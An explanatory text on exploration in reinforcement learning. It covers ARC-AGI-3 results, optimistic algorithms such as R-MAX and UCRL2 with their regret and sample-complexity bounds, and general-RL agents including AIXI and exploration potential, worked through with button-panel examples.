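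ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on games that the Foundation keeps from general release. It used the standard setup, which lets a model carry notes forward. The same model scored 99.9% with an adapter for its provider's interface, according to EconoTimes (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter by December. The winner of the Foundation's competition, whose entries had to run offline, scored 72.56%.

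These scores measure more than exploration, because a player also has to make sense of the grid, infer the goal and plan. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested how much of the difficulty is visual by recreating the logic of five public games in short strings of text, as closely as the spatial puzzles allowed. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, and people no longer had an advantage in number of steps. The early low scores may therefore reflect difficulty reading the grid as much as difficulty exploring.

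Liew (2026) argues in *Explore Before You Solve* that the 25 public games don't test exploration, because blind strategies such as repeating one action worked on all of them. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a random agent scored zero in Liew's own tests and the Foundation deliberately makes the first level of each game easy enough that random play sometimes beats it. The objection is still a good reason to give more weight to results on the unreleased games.

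## What planned exploration saves over random action

When random actions rarely lead to anything informative, an agent can use what it has learned to reach states with actions it hasn't tried. For this it needs a record of where its actions have led, but the record can be incomplete.

### Treating untried actions as promising

Brafman and Tennenholtz gave a simple method in *R-max* (2002). The agent keeps a model of the environment and marks each pair of a state and an action as known or unknown. In the model, an unknown pair pays the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state that pays it forever. All pairs start as unknown, and the agent then repeats four steps:

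1. It calculates the best policy for the model over a fixed number of steps.
2. It follows this policy and records each reward and each new state.
3. When it has tried a pair m times, it marks the pair as known and replaces the optimistic entry with what it observed.
4. It calculates a new policy for the updated model.

The agent always takes the action that looks best in its model. Untried actions look best until it has tried them, so it explores without setting out to. This principle, called optimism in the face of uncertainty, was already common in reinforcement learning when Brafman and Tennenholtz justified it formally.

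This example uses the corridor where every wrong button sends the display back to 0. Only number 20 pays coins, and the agent knows that each button always has the same effect at a given number, so one try is enough. It has tried neither button at 0, so it presses one. If the display goes to 1, the agent presses one of the two untried buttons there. If that sends the display back to 0, the nearest untried button is the other one at 0, so the agent presses it next, and the display stays at 0. The agent has now tried both buttons at 0, so it plans a route of two presses: the right button at 0, then the untried button at 1.

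Every trip from 0 ends either in a wrong press or at 20. A trip that ends with a wrong press at number i takes i + 1 presses. The agent never repeats a wrong press, so these trips take at most 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 presses in total, and the final trip to 20 takes another 20. The agent therefore needs at most 230 presses, and 211 on average, while random pressing takes about two million. An agent that ignored the buttons it had skipped would need 125 on average, but it could miss a reward that one of them leads to.

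If the agent can't assume that the buttons are reliable, it has to try each one m times, and the total rises to at most 210m + 20 presses. For m = 100 this is 21,020, still about a hundredth of what random pressing takes.

The method works in general because an optimistic plan has only two possible outcomes. Over the length of one plan, the agent either earns nearly as much as it could or has a fair chance of trying an unknown pair. The model errs only on the high side, so the plan's predicted reward is at least as high as the best policy's real reward. The prediction can be wrong only if the agent reaches an unknown pair. If rewards are at most 1 and the chance of reaching such a pair is below 10%, the agent's real average reward is within 0.1 of the prediction, and therefore within 0.1 of the best. If the chance is higher, the agent will often learn something, and it can make only SKm tries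 of unknown pairs before it knows them all. (Small errors in the known pairs add a little to these figures.)

An earlier algorithm, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's E³ ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), was the first with a guarantee of this kind. The agent calculates whether it can explore efficiently from where it is. If it can't, it follows the best policy for the model it has learned. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, E³ needs a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem, while occasional random exploration can take exponentially long on a chain like the resetting corridor. Brafman and Tennenholtz left the choice between exploring and exploiting implicit so that their method would also work against an opponent, who might otherwise block an agent that had decided to explore.

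These guarantees describe how fast the learning time grows, but the actual numbers can be impractically large. Suppose the agent must come within 0.1 coins per step of the best average in the corridor of 20 moves. The formula in Brafman and Tennenholtz's proof then requires about 4.7 quadrillion tries of each button. An agent that made that many tries would beat random pressing only in corridors of more than about 70 moves. In practice one would choose a much smaller m, but Rao and Whiteson report that R-MAX still performs poorly because the agent acts randomly in each state until it has enough data.

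### Diameter and regret

R-MAX resembles explore-then-commit applied separately to each state-action pair, since the agent never revises its estimate for a known pair. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer point out in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) that the guarantees for E³ and R-MAX imply regret of order T^(2/3) at best. Explore-then-commit has the same rate in a bandit with unknown gaps.

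The UCRL2 algorithm uses partial evidence. The agent considers every Markov decision process that fits its results so far, within a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of tries. It picks the process that would allow the highest average reward and follows the best policy for it. Once its total visits to any state-action pair have doubled since its last choice, it updates the margins and chooses again.

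The cost depends on the diameter D. For any two states, take the policy that gets from one to the other fastest on average. The diameter is the longest such average time over all pairs of states. With rewards between 0 and 1, Jaksch and colleagues prove that the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34 · DS · √(KT ln(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. Regret here is measured against the best possible average reward per step.

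The bound grows with √T, as it does for a bandit, and with √(SK) because there are SK state-action pairs to learn. The diameter D limits how much more one state can be worth than another, because an agent in the worse state could reach the better one in D steps on average, losing at most one coin per step. An error in the estimated transition probabilities can therefore reduce the reward by up to D times the size of the error. The remaining factor of √S arises because the agent has to estimate a distribution over S possible next states for each pair. Multiplying D, √S and √(SKT) gives DS√(KT).

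No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If S and K are at least 10, and D and T are large enough, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015 · √(DSKT) in some environment. In the proof, the agent moves between a poor state that pays nothing and a good state that pays a coin at every step. Almost every action has a 4/D chance of switching states, but one action in the poor state has a slightly higher chance. The agent has to find that action among roughly SK/4 candidates spread over many copies of the poor state. Switches are rare, so each try provides little evidence. The better action is worth a lot because the agent stays in the good state for a long time after reaching it.

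Both versions of the corridor have a diameter of 20. When a wrong button moves the display back one step, the two ends are farthest apart, at 20 presses. When a wrong button returns the display to 0, getting from 20 to 19 also takes 20 presses, one to return to 0 and 19 more to reach 19. Random pressing takes about 5,000 times as long to cross the second corridor as the first, so a small diameter guarantees that a short route exists but doesn't guarantee that random pressing will find it quickly.

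The number of states has to be manageable too. The password panel with two buttons and 20 presses has a diameter of only 38, but its display can show more than a million different sequences, and the agent may have to test most of them. The corridor where either button returns the display to 0 half the time has only 21 states, but planning saves nothing there because the diameter is 2,097,150.

### Mapping an environment before there is a goal

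An agent may have time to explore before it is given a goal. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides this task into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes and sees states but no rewards. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must find a policy within ε of the best without exploring further. The data it has collected must be enough to do this for any reward function, even one chosen to make the task as hard as possible.

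For each state and each step of the episode, the algorithm assigns a reward only for being in that state at that step, and it learns policies that earn this reward. It then runs policies picked at random from all of these and uses the results to estimate where every action leads. It can neglect states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability, because they hardly affect any policy's total reward. Every other state and action appears in the data at least 1/(2SKH) times as often as it would under the policy most likely to reach it.

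This takes on the order of H⁵S²K/ε² episodes when ε is small. Jin and colleagues also proved that any method needs at least on the order of H²S²K/ε² episodes. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, lowered the upper bound to H⁴S²K/ε² by having the agent seek out whatever would most reduce its uncertainty. Later work lowered it to H³S²K/ε². Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that no method can improve on this order if the effects of actions can differ from one step of the episode to the next.

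When the agent knows the reward function from the start, the corresponding number of episodes is H³SK/ε². With 100 states, ten actions, 20 steps per episode and ε = 0.1, that is 800 million episodes, compared with 80 billion for a map that serves any goal (leaving out constants and logarithms). The extra factor of S has the same source as in the regret bound for UCRL2. The agent needs the probability of every next state to plan for all possible goals, whereas for a single goal it mainly needs to know how valuable each action's consequences are on average. Ridel and Cohen show that the extra factor disappears if the goal will come from a known list of moderate length.

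This phase resembles the start of a bandit problem, since in both cases the agent has seen no reward that favours one action over another. In a bandit, the agent can do little better than try all actions equally often. In an environment with states, it has a reason to prefer some actions even before it has a goal, because they lead to places it hasn't mapped. In the resetting corridor, a planning agent can try both buttons at every number in at most 252 presses, while random pressing needs about 3.9 million for an even chance of doing so. Unlike the bandit agent, which loses reward with every poor action, an agent without a goal loses only time.

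R-MAX can also explore without rewards, but inefficiently. According to Ridel and Cohen, it then needs on the order of H¹¹S²K/ε³ episodes.

### Burn-in

In the corridor of 20 moves, the UCRL2 bound with δ = 0.05 is higher than T for the first 10.6 billion steps. Until then it guarantees nothing, because an agent can't lose more than one coin per step. More recent algorithms have regret bounds of the optimal order, but often only after a very long burn-in, which is the number of steps or episodes before the bound reaches that order.

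Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, removed the burn-in for Markov decision processes with episodes of fixed length. For N episodes with H steps each, the best possible order of regret is

min( √(SKH³N), HN )

where HN is the most the agent can lose. The first algorithm to match this for large N had an additional term of H³S²K in its bound, so it was optimal only after about S³KH³ episodes. With 100 states, ten actions and 20 steps, that is 80 billion episodes. Later algorithms reduced it to 200 million. Zhang and colleagues proved that a modified version of one of these, an optimistic algorithm called MVP, has the optimal order from the very first episode, up to logarithmic factors.

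The main obstacle had been the size of the model, which contains about S²K probabilities for each step of the episode. Earlier proofs worked only when the agent had far more than S² observations. The new proof uses the fact that an agent can choose well long before it has estimated every probability accurately.

An algorithm without burn-in still has an initial phase. The term HN is the smaller of the two until N reaches SKH, which is 20,000 episodes in the example. Until then, the lower bound allows regret to grow in proportion to the number of episodes for any algorithm. Removing the burn-in means the agent wastes no time beyond this phase, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm's regret bound contains the fifth power of a logarithm, and if its unspecified constant is 1, the formula drops below HN only after about 2.4 trillion episodes. The theorem settles how regret grows, but it gives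 no practical estimate of how long an agent should expect to explore.

Without episodes, nothing returns the agent to a starting state, and progress has been slower. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) replaces the diameter D with the span, which is the largest difference in total reward that the starting state can make and is never larger than D. In the corridor the span is 20, because an agent that starts at 0 collects 20 fewer coins than one that starts at 20. The only earlier practical algorithm with the optimal order of regret, √(span · SKT), had a burn-in of span¹⁰ · S⁴⁰K²⁰ steps, or about 10⁷² for the corridor.

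Zamir and colleagues reduce it to the order of span² · S³K, or about 7.4 million steps. If the agent knows the span in advance, the figure falls to span · S³K, or about 370,000. They prove that part of this difference is unavoidable. In some environments, the regret of any algorithm that doesn't know the span must include an extra term of at least the order of span² · SK, while an agent that knows the span can keep the extra term proportional to the span. In deterministic environments, their algorithm's regret hardly grows with T.

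Removing one inefficiency can bring back another. In some problems, the rules are the same at every step of an episode and the total reward per episode is at most 1. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, prove that regret over N episodes then need not depend on their length at all. It is of order

√(SKN) + S⁸K³

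up to logarithms of other quantities. For an environment the size of the corridor, with 21 states and two actions, the second term dominates for the first 2 × 10²¹ episodes. An older bound contains the logarithm of the episode length but has a much smaller extra term. Even for episodes of a billion steps, its burn-in is only about 380,000 episodes by the same rough calculation. The new theorem answers a question of principle, whether long episodes make learning harder in themselves, but the older guarantee is stronger for any run of realistic length.

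According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the corresponding question for agents that discount the future is not fully settled either.

### Low regret and a good final policy

A low-regret agent mostly follows good policies, so you can find a good policy by running such an agent for a while and picking one of its policies at random. In the worst case, this is as efficient as any other method. But Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Beyond No Regret*, show that in some environments it can be arbitrarily slower than exploring specifically to find a good policy.

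Suppose each episode starts with a choice between two buttons. Button 1 is better and usually leads to room A, but one time in 1,000 it leads to room B. Button 2 always leads to room B. In each room the agent has to choose again, and in room B one action is better than the other by 0.1. Finding out which one takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 visits. An agent with low regret nearly always presses button 1, so it needs about 100,000 episodes to make those visits. An agent that cares only about the final policy can press button 2 every time and make them in about 100.

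Under the best policy, the agent in this example enters room B once in 1,000 episodes, so always choosing wrongly there would lower its average reward by only 0.0001 per episode. The delay therefore matters only if the agent needs the best policy exactly, or to within less than 0.0001. However, *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (2022) proves that low-regret learners can also be slow to find a policy that is merely close to the best. For large environments that the agent describes with d numerical features, it constructs cases in which such learners need at least d times as many episodes as a method designed to find a near-best policy.

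*Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that, in individual environments, the regret an agent must incur has no clear relationship to the time it takes to identify a good policy. As in a bandit, a low-regret agent gathers little evidence about the actions it avoids, but in these environments it also fails to visit the places where those actions lead.

### States the agent must recognise and remember

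Planned exploration requires the agent to recognize states it has visited before, which Brafman and Tennenholtz assume it can always do. The agent also has to keep a record for every state, and these records become large. Zhang and colleagues note that a learner with a full model may have to store on the order of S²KH numbers. A learner that stores only the estimated values of actions, as in Q-learning, needs SKH.

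Suppose a panel has ten buttons and 20 lamps that can each be on or off. The lamps have about a million possible states, so the agent has to test over ten million pairs of state and button. A complete table of transition probabilities would have 11 trillion entries, although the agent could save space by storing only the transitions it has seen. If just five of the lamps affect what the buttons do, there are only 32 different situations. But R-MAX treats each of them as 32,768 separate states, and the agent has to test the buttons again in every one.

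An agent can sometimes reduce the number of state-action pairs it has to learn by learning different parts of the environment separately. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) extends R-MAX to rewards that depend on past events, such as a coin for visiting two places in the right order. The agent learns where actions lead independently of its progress towards the reward. With 100 states, ten actions and five stages of progress, it has 1,500 entries to learn instead of 5,000.

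Optimism can also fail if some states are impossible to reach. If the agent's list of states includes a display of 21, but no button ever leads there, UCRL2 keeps assigning that state the highest possible reward and a small chance of being reached. Jaksch and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may then never find the best policy. Their regret bound doesn't apply either, because the diameter is infinite.

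When the agent can't see the states, even a long run may not be enough to keep regret low. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) studies actions whose payouts depend on hidden states. Its algorithm needs a limit on how much these states can matter, but the limit is unknown, so it uses a guess that grows over time. The regret guarantee takes effect only once the guess is high enough. A faster-growing guess reaches that point sooner but raises the regret bound afterwards. However the agent sets the guess, for every run length there is some environment in which its regret is proportional to the number of steps.

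## Agents that assume almost nothing about the environment

An agent can plan its exploration when it recognises situations it has been in before. If the next observation can depend on the whole history, no situation recurs. A panel of buttons might start to give larger rewards after exactly a million presses, or only after 29 presses of button 2 in a row. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, studied what an agent can achieve if it knows only that its environment is deterministic and computable, meaning that some computer program could work out every observation and reward from the history.

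### Optimal in the limit or optimal on average

Such an agent can't act well from the start, so Lattimore and Hutter ask only how well it acts in the long run. They define a policy's value at each step as the discounted average of the rewards still to come. The agent's shortfall is the best value that any policy could achieve from the current history, minus the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall approaches zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the average of its shortfalls over all steps so far approaches zero. A weakly optimal agent can go on making large mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

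No deterministic policy is strongly optimal, whatever computable discounting is used. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the agent faces a panel where button 1 always pays half a coin and button 2 pays nothing. The next 29 steps always carry about a quarter of the total weight, so whenever the agent starts a run of 29 presses of button 2, its shortfall is at least about an eighth. A strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so after some step it never does it again. Now suppose a second panel is identical, except that after that step, 29 presses of button 2 in a row make button 2 pay a whole coin every time. The agent sees the same rewards on both panels, so it acts the same way on both and never discovers the difference. On the second panel, its value stays at 0.5 or less, although about 0.75 is possible.

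For the same reason, no initial phase of exploration is long enough. However long the phase lasts, some computable environment behaves like the one in the first panel until the phase ends, and then starts to differ.

Weak optimality allows the agent to keep testing, but whether it can test enough depends on how it discounts future rewards. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that gives step k a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). Half of the remaining weight at step t then falls on steps t to 2t − 1, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, as they think people generally do. Suppose button 1 pays 0.5 and button 2 pays 0.25, but pressing button 2 at every step from some t to 2t makes it pay a whole coin from then on. This is worth 5/8 to the agent, compared with 1/2 for staying on button 1, but the test takes as long as the agent has already been running. If the agent keeps running such tests,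 its average shortfall doesn't approach zero on a panel where they never succeed, and if it stops, it misses the whole coin on a panel where a later test would have succeeded. No deterministic policy is therefore even weakly optimal under this discounting.

With a constant discount factor, the tests that matter have a fixed length, which shrinks relative to the agent's age. This makes weak optimality possible, but not for a deterministic agent that is a computer program, because an environment could run the same program to predict each action and reward only a different one. Lattimore and Hutter don't find this very worrying, since such an environment is about as complex as the agent and the world usually isn't adversarial. They add that it could matter if the environment is itself a learning agent.

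### Bursts of random action

The weakly optimal agent that Lattimore and Hutter construct has a numbered list of all deterministic computable environments. At most steps, it finds the first environment on the list that fits its entire history and acts optimally for that one. But at step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of about ln t random actions. In a million steps it starts about 14 bursts, which take up around 100 steps in total. The agent keeps starting bursts forever, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but the fraction of its time spent on them shrinks to zero.

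The proof starts from the fact that the agent can change its model only finitely often, because it never goes back to a model that the evidence has refuted and never moves past the true environment on the list. So from some step on it keeps the same model. Suppose this model is wrong in a way that keeps the agent's average shortfall from vanishing. Then infinitely many bursts start when the shortfall is large. Once the bursts are long enough, each has the same small chance of matching the truly optimal policy for as many steps as it takes to contradict the model. With probability 1, one of these bursts succeeds, so the agent can't have kept the model.

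Isolated random actions would not be enough, because the agent could easily miss a reward that requires several unusual actions in a row. If it took a random action with probability 1/t at step t, it would on average explore on two consecutive steps only once in its entire life.

The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. Suppose the agent has two buttons and has settled on the plain panel as its model, when in fact 29 presses of button 2 in a row would unlock the whole coin. Its bursts reach 29 steps only after about four trillion steps. Pressing at random then takes about a billion presses on average to produce the right run, and the agent's bursts add up to that many presses only after around 10^20,000 steps.

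### Trying the most favourable candidate first

An agent with a finite list of candidate environments can do far better. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) proposes an agent that picks the candidate in which it could earn the most reward. It follows the best policy for that candidate until an observation rules the candidate out, then picks again from those that still fit its observations. The example below has three buttons, three candidates and γ = 0.9. The last column gives the best total discounted reward.

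| Candidate | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 for the first four presses in a row, then 1 | 0 | 6.56 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose C is true. The agent starts with A and presses button 2. The first four presses pay nothing, as A predicts, but the fifth also pays nothing, which refutes A. The agent moves to B and presses button 3. That pays nothing, so only C is left, and the agent presses button 1 from then on. Its six mistakes cost it three coins. If A had been true, the agent would have acted optimally from its first press.

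Sunehag and Hutter count a step as an error if the agent's expected total from there on is more than ε below the best possible. With M deterministic candidates, one of them true, the number of errors is at most

(M − 1) · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ)

For three candidates, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.4, this gives 64, compared with the six errors in the example. The fraction is roughly the number of steps after which the remaining rewards add up to less than ε. As with R-MAX, when the agent follows an optimistic plan, it either earns close to the best possible amount over that many steps or learns something. So the agent can only make an error shortly before an observation refutes a candidate, which happens at most M − 1 times because no observation contradicts the true candidate.

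The agent may never find out which candidate is true. If button 1 gives a reward of 0.5 and button 2 gives 0.3, but the agent's candidate predicts 0.5 for button 1 and nothing for button 2, the agent presses button 1 forever. It gets as much reward as it would if it knew the truth, so the missing knowledge is not actionable in the sense used earlier.

A Bayesian agent with the same candidates can do worse. Sunehag and Hutter describe a line of six positions where the agent starts at one end. Staying there pays nothing, each of the next four positions costs 1 coin per step, and the last either pays or costs 1 coin per step. At γ = 0.9, a Bayesian agent that considers both possibilities equally likely expects to lose about 1.5 coins by going to the far end, so it stays put and never learns which is true. The optimistic agent goes and either gains about 3.1 coins or loses about 6.1. This is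 a bad gamble by the Bayesian agent's standards, but Sunehag and Hutter defend it for agents that can plan only a short way ahead and will act for much longer, since a discovery may keep bringing rewards long after the planning horizon.

The bound grows in proportion to the number of candidates, and the password example shows that this can't be avoided in general. But one observation can sometimes rule out many candidates at once. Suppose a panel has 20 lamps, each permanently on or off, and the agent doesn't know which are on. There are about a million candidates, but Sunehag and Hutter break them down into 40 "laws", two for each lamp. At most 20 of these laws can be false, so the bound allows for 20 refutations instead of a million. Markov decision processes have a similar structure, because learning where one action leads rules out every candidate in which it leads somewhere else.

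### Candidates that involve chance

If candidates involve chance, a single observation may not refute any of them. The agent also can't estimate probabilities by counting, because no history occurs twice. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) presents an algorithm, MERL, that tests candidates by the total rewards they predict. At each step, MERL looks for two surviving candidates and a policy for which the predicted totals differ most. If they differ by more than ε/4, the agent follows that policy for a fixed number of steps, 53 for the values above, and compares the actual total with both predictions. It discards a candidate once the accumulated errors are too large to be due to chance. If all surviving candidates predict roughly the same total for every policy the agent might follow, it stops exploring and acts on any of them.

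With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps on which MERL's policy falls more than ε short of the best is at most of order

N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · ln²(N/(δε(1 − γ)))

for N candidates, up to smaller logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. The constants are enormous, however. For three candidates, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.4 and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof gives about 30 trillion steps.

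MERL also explores when it doesn't need to. If one option is worth between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, it investigates the first because its value is less certain, even though it can't be the better option. Sunehag and Hutter consider this irrational and combine MERL's test with an optimistic choice of action. They prove nearly the same bound for an agent that maximizes only its next reward, and conjecture that it also holds for agents that plan further ahead.

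Lattimore and colleagues extend their bound to some infinite classes. If a finite number of candidates can approximate every environment in the class to within ε, that number replaces N in the bound. Without such a condition, there is generally no finite bound.

### Why a wide class gives a weak guarantee

The class of all computable environments is far too large for such a bound. A universal prior favors simpler environments by giving each one a probability of roughly 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. This seems a natural solution, but adding a secret turns many simple programs into complicated environments.

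Take a short program P for the password panel with two buttons, which reads the password from a string of n bits. Each of the 2ⁿ possible strings makes a separate candidate, with a program n bits longer than P. Together, these candidates have a probability of about

2ⁿ · 2^(−|P| − n) = 2^(−|P|)

where |P| is the length of P. The length of the secret cancels out. If P has ten bits, the whole family has a probability of about 1 in 1,000, however long the password is. (P also has to specify n, but that takes only on the order of ln n extra bits.)

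Regret compares the agent with one that already knows both the program and the secret. As before, the agent has to try about half of the passwords for an even chance of finding the right one. A trillion steps are not enough for a 40-bit password, and squaring the number of steps only about doubles the length of password the agent can find. Even if the agent could learn the bits one at a time, it would need n observations for an n-bit password. Regret per step, averaged over the prior, therefore falls extremely slowly, even if the class contains no traps.

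A possible remedy is to compare the agent with one that knows P but not the password. Doing this in general requires a way to separate an environment's structure from its arbitrary details, which algorithmic statistics provides. It describes an object by a program and a string of data. Among the descriptions whose total length is nearly as short as possible, it chooses the one with the shortest program. That program describes the structure, and the string holds the details. All 2ⁿ password panels then count as a single hypothesis, and the comparison doesn't penalize the agent for not knowing secrets that no agent could guess. The agent doesn't find the password any sooner, but the guarantee no longer depends on something impossible.

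### Environments that let the agent recover

Another approach is to restrict the class to environments where the agent can make up for its mistakes. In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) call an environment recoverable if the best long-run average reward is still within reach after any finite sequence of actions. It is value-stable if the agent can also recover quickly, meaning that an agent that learned how the environment works after k bad actions could catch up with one that had acted optimally all along, except for a loss that grows more slowly than k.

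For any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in every environment in the class. The agent mostly acts as if the first environment in the class that fits its history were the true one. Occasionally it picks another in which it could earn a higher average, and tries to earn that much. If it fails, it discards that candidate and later tries the next. Value-stability lets the agent recover quickly from these attempts, so their effect on its average becomes negligible in the long run. Any finite Markov decision process in which the agent can always get from any state to any other is value-stable, and so are some environments that can't be reduced to finitely many states.

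The environment must let the agent recover from its mistakes quickly, not just eventually. Suppose button 1 always pays 1 coin. On the plain panel, button 2 never pays. On each of the other panels, button 2 starts to pay 2 coins once the agent has pressed it more times in a row than it has pressed button 1 in total, provided it has pressed button 1 at least a certain number of times, which differs from panel to panel. After a million presses of button 1, the agent would have to press button 2 more than a million times in a row to test whether it starts to pay. If the agent keeps running such tests, its average on the plain panel repeatedly drops to half a coin or less per press, but if it stops, it misses the 2 coins on some other panel.

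Ryabko and Hutter show that value-stability isn't strictly necessary, because an agent can learn this class if the plain panel is excluded from it. It also isn't sufficient for uncountable classes. For example, suppose the environment can be any infinite sequence of bits and the agent has to predict the next one. The agent loses only one reward per mistake, but for every deterministic policy there is a sequence that makes all its predictions wrong.

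### Counting surprises instead of candidates

A bound can also depend on how many unpredictable outcomes the agent can encounter. An outcome is predictable if all candidates that fit the agent's observations so far agree about it. The prediction dimension of a class of candidates is the length of the longest sequence of outcomes in which none is predictable from the ones before it. This dimension is always smaller than the number of candidates, and often much smaller.

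Suppose a panel has ten buttons and a ring of 100 lamps. Each lamp's next state depends on the button pressed and the current states of the lamp and its two neighbours. The same unknown rule applies to every lamp, and the reward averages a similar local rule over the ring. The ring has more than 10³⁰ possible states, but the prediction dimension is at most 2³ × (10 + 1) = 88, because the agent can apply what it learns from one lamp to all the others. For the panel with an n-bit password, the dimension is 2ⁿ − 1, because each failed attempt rules out only one password.

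In deterministic Markov decision processes without traps, an agent that discounts the future over H = 1/(1 − γ) steps can keep its Bayesian regret to order H^(2/3). The bound depends on the prediction dimension and on how widely the prior spreads its probability, not on the number of states. If the environment involves chance, a bound based on different dimensions is of order √(H ln H), but its proof makes the stronger assumption that no action can reduce the agent's long-run value at all. One of the dimensions in this second bound grows exponentially with the number of lamps if they all change at once, though treating the lamps as changing one after another avoids this.

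### Competing with simpler policies

An agent can also be designed for any environment and judged against a lower standard. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) study an agent that summarises its history as one of S internal states and chooses its action from that state alone. It uses an optimistic form of Q-learning and plans over a horizon that grows with time t as t^(1/5).

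They compare it with policies whose averaging time is at most τ. The averaging time measures how long a policy has to run before its average reward shows how good it is: after T steps, the expected average must be within τ/T of its long-run value, whatever happened before. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret against the best such policy is at most

(√(SK) + τ) · T^(4/5) + SK · T^(1/5) + τ⁵ + ΔT

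where Δ is now the distortion, the largest difference in an action's true value between two histories that the agent puts in the same internal state. The complexity of the environment doesn't appear in the bound. A password that takes a billion years to find makes no difference if no policy in the comparison knows it and the agent's states don't distort the values.

In one example, an agent runs a service station and sees only whether a customer is waiting. Fast service costs 50 cents per step, and customers pay a dollar each, but slow service drives later customers away. Demand depends on the longest of the last twelve service times, which the agent doesn't track. In simulations, it still learned to use fast service. Two simpler agents that underestimated the effect of service on demand kept using slow service.

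Because the agent assumes so little, the bound on its average regret shrinks slowly. With 100 internal states, ten actions and an averaging time of 20, the bound guarantees nothing for roughly the first 370 million steps, even if its unspecified constant is 1. Average regret may also never vanish if the distortion isn't zero. Dong and colleagues prove that it eventually falls to at most four times the distortion, provided the best policy based on the internal states has a finite averaging time.

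The guarantee covers any environment, but it is also weak in some of them, because it compares the agent only with policies whose long-run average reward is the same after every possible history. If the environment contains a state that gives no reward and that the agent can never leave, every such policy has an average of zero, which is easy to match.

### AIXI and the fear of deviating

Even AIXI, a Bayesian agent that plans optimally with a universal prior, is not weakly asymptotically optimal. Marcus Hutter, who introduced AIXI, once conjectured that it was, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. Incomplete learning in the discounted bandit is a simpler case of the same problem.

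With a bad prior, AIXI may never explore. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy there is a "dogmatic" universal prior that makes AIXI follow it, as long as the agent's expected reward from doing so stays above some small ε. The prior assigns most of its probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates.

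Suppose the policy is to press button 1 forever and ε is 0.1. The agent gives the punishing environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε), or about 91%. A deviation is therefore worth at most 0.091 coins per step, even if it would otherwise bring a whole coin at every step. If the agent expects 0.15 coins per step from button 1, it keeps pressing it. Its experience can't change the 91%, because both environments produce the same results for an agent that never deviates. The agent might try something else only if the expected reward from button 1 fell to 0.1 coins per step or below.

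The choice of universal prior matters much less for an agent that only predicts. Switching priors adds at most a fixed number of errors when the agent predicts a computable sequence, because it sees every outcome regardless of its prediction. AIXI learns to predict the results of only the actions it takes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another prior that keeps AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time, from acting at all.

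Avoiding dogmatic priors doesn't fully solve the problem. Leike and Hutter point out that no one has found a natural way to single out a good universal prior, and Orseau's result doesn't depend on a badly chosen one. Sunehag and Hutter suggest using several priors and acting on the most optimistic, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the agent's dependence on any one of them.

### How much exploration is enough

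The other remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own beliefs recommend. Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, gives a measure of how much exploration is still needed:

EP = Σ w(ν) · |V(ν) − V̂(ν)|

The sum runs over all candidates ν, and w(ν) is the agent's current probability for ν. V(ν) is what the best policy for ν would earn if ν were true, and V̂(ν) is what the agent currently expects that same policy to earn. On the earlier panel with ten candidates, each policy would earn 0.9 coins per press if its candidate were true, but the agent expects 0.18, so EP starts at 0.72. A coin from button 3 lowers EP to about 0.58. Learning the rhythm of an irrelevant lamp leaves EP unchanged, so EP roughly measures the actionable knowledge the agent still lacks.

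Leike proves that if exploration potential (EP) approaches zero, an agent that then follows its best current estimate becomes asymptotically optimal. Conversely, an asymptotically optimal agent must bring EP to zero if every environment in the class has a clearly unique best policy. An agent that always does what looks best generally doesn't bring EP to zero.

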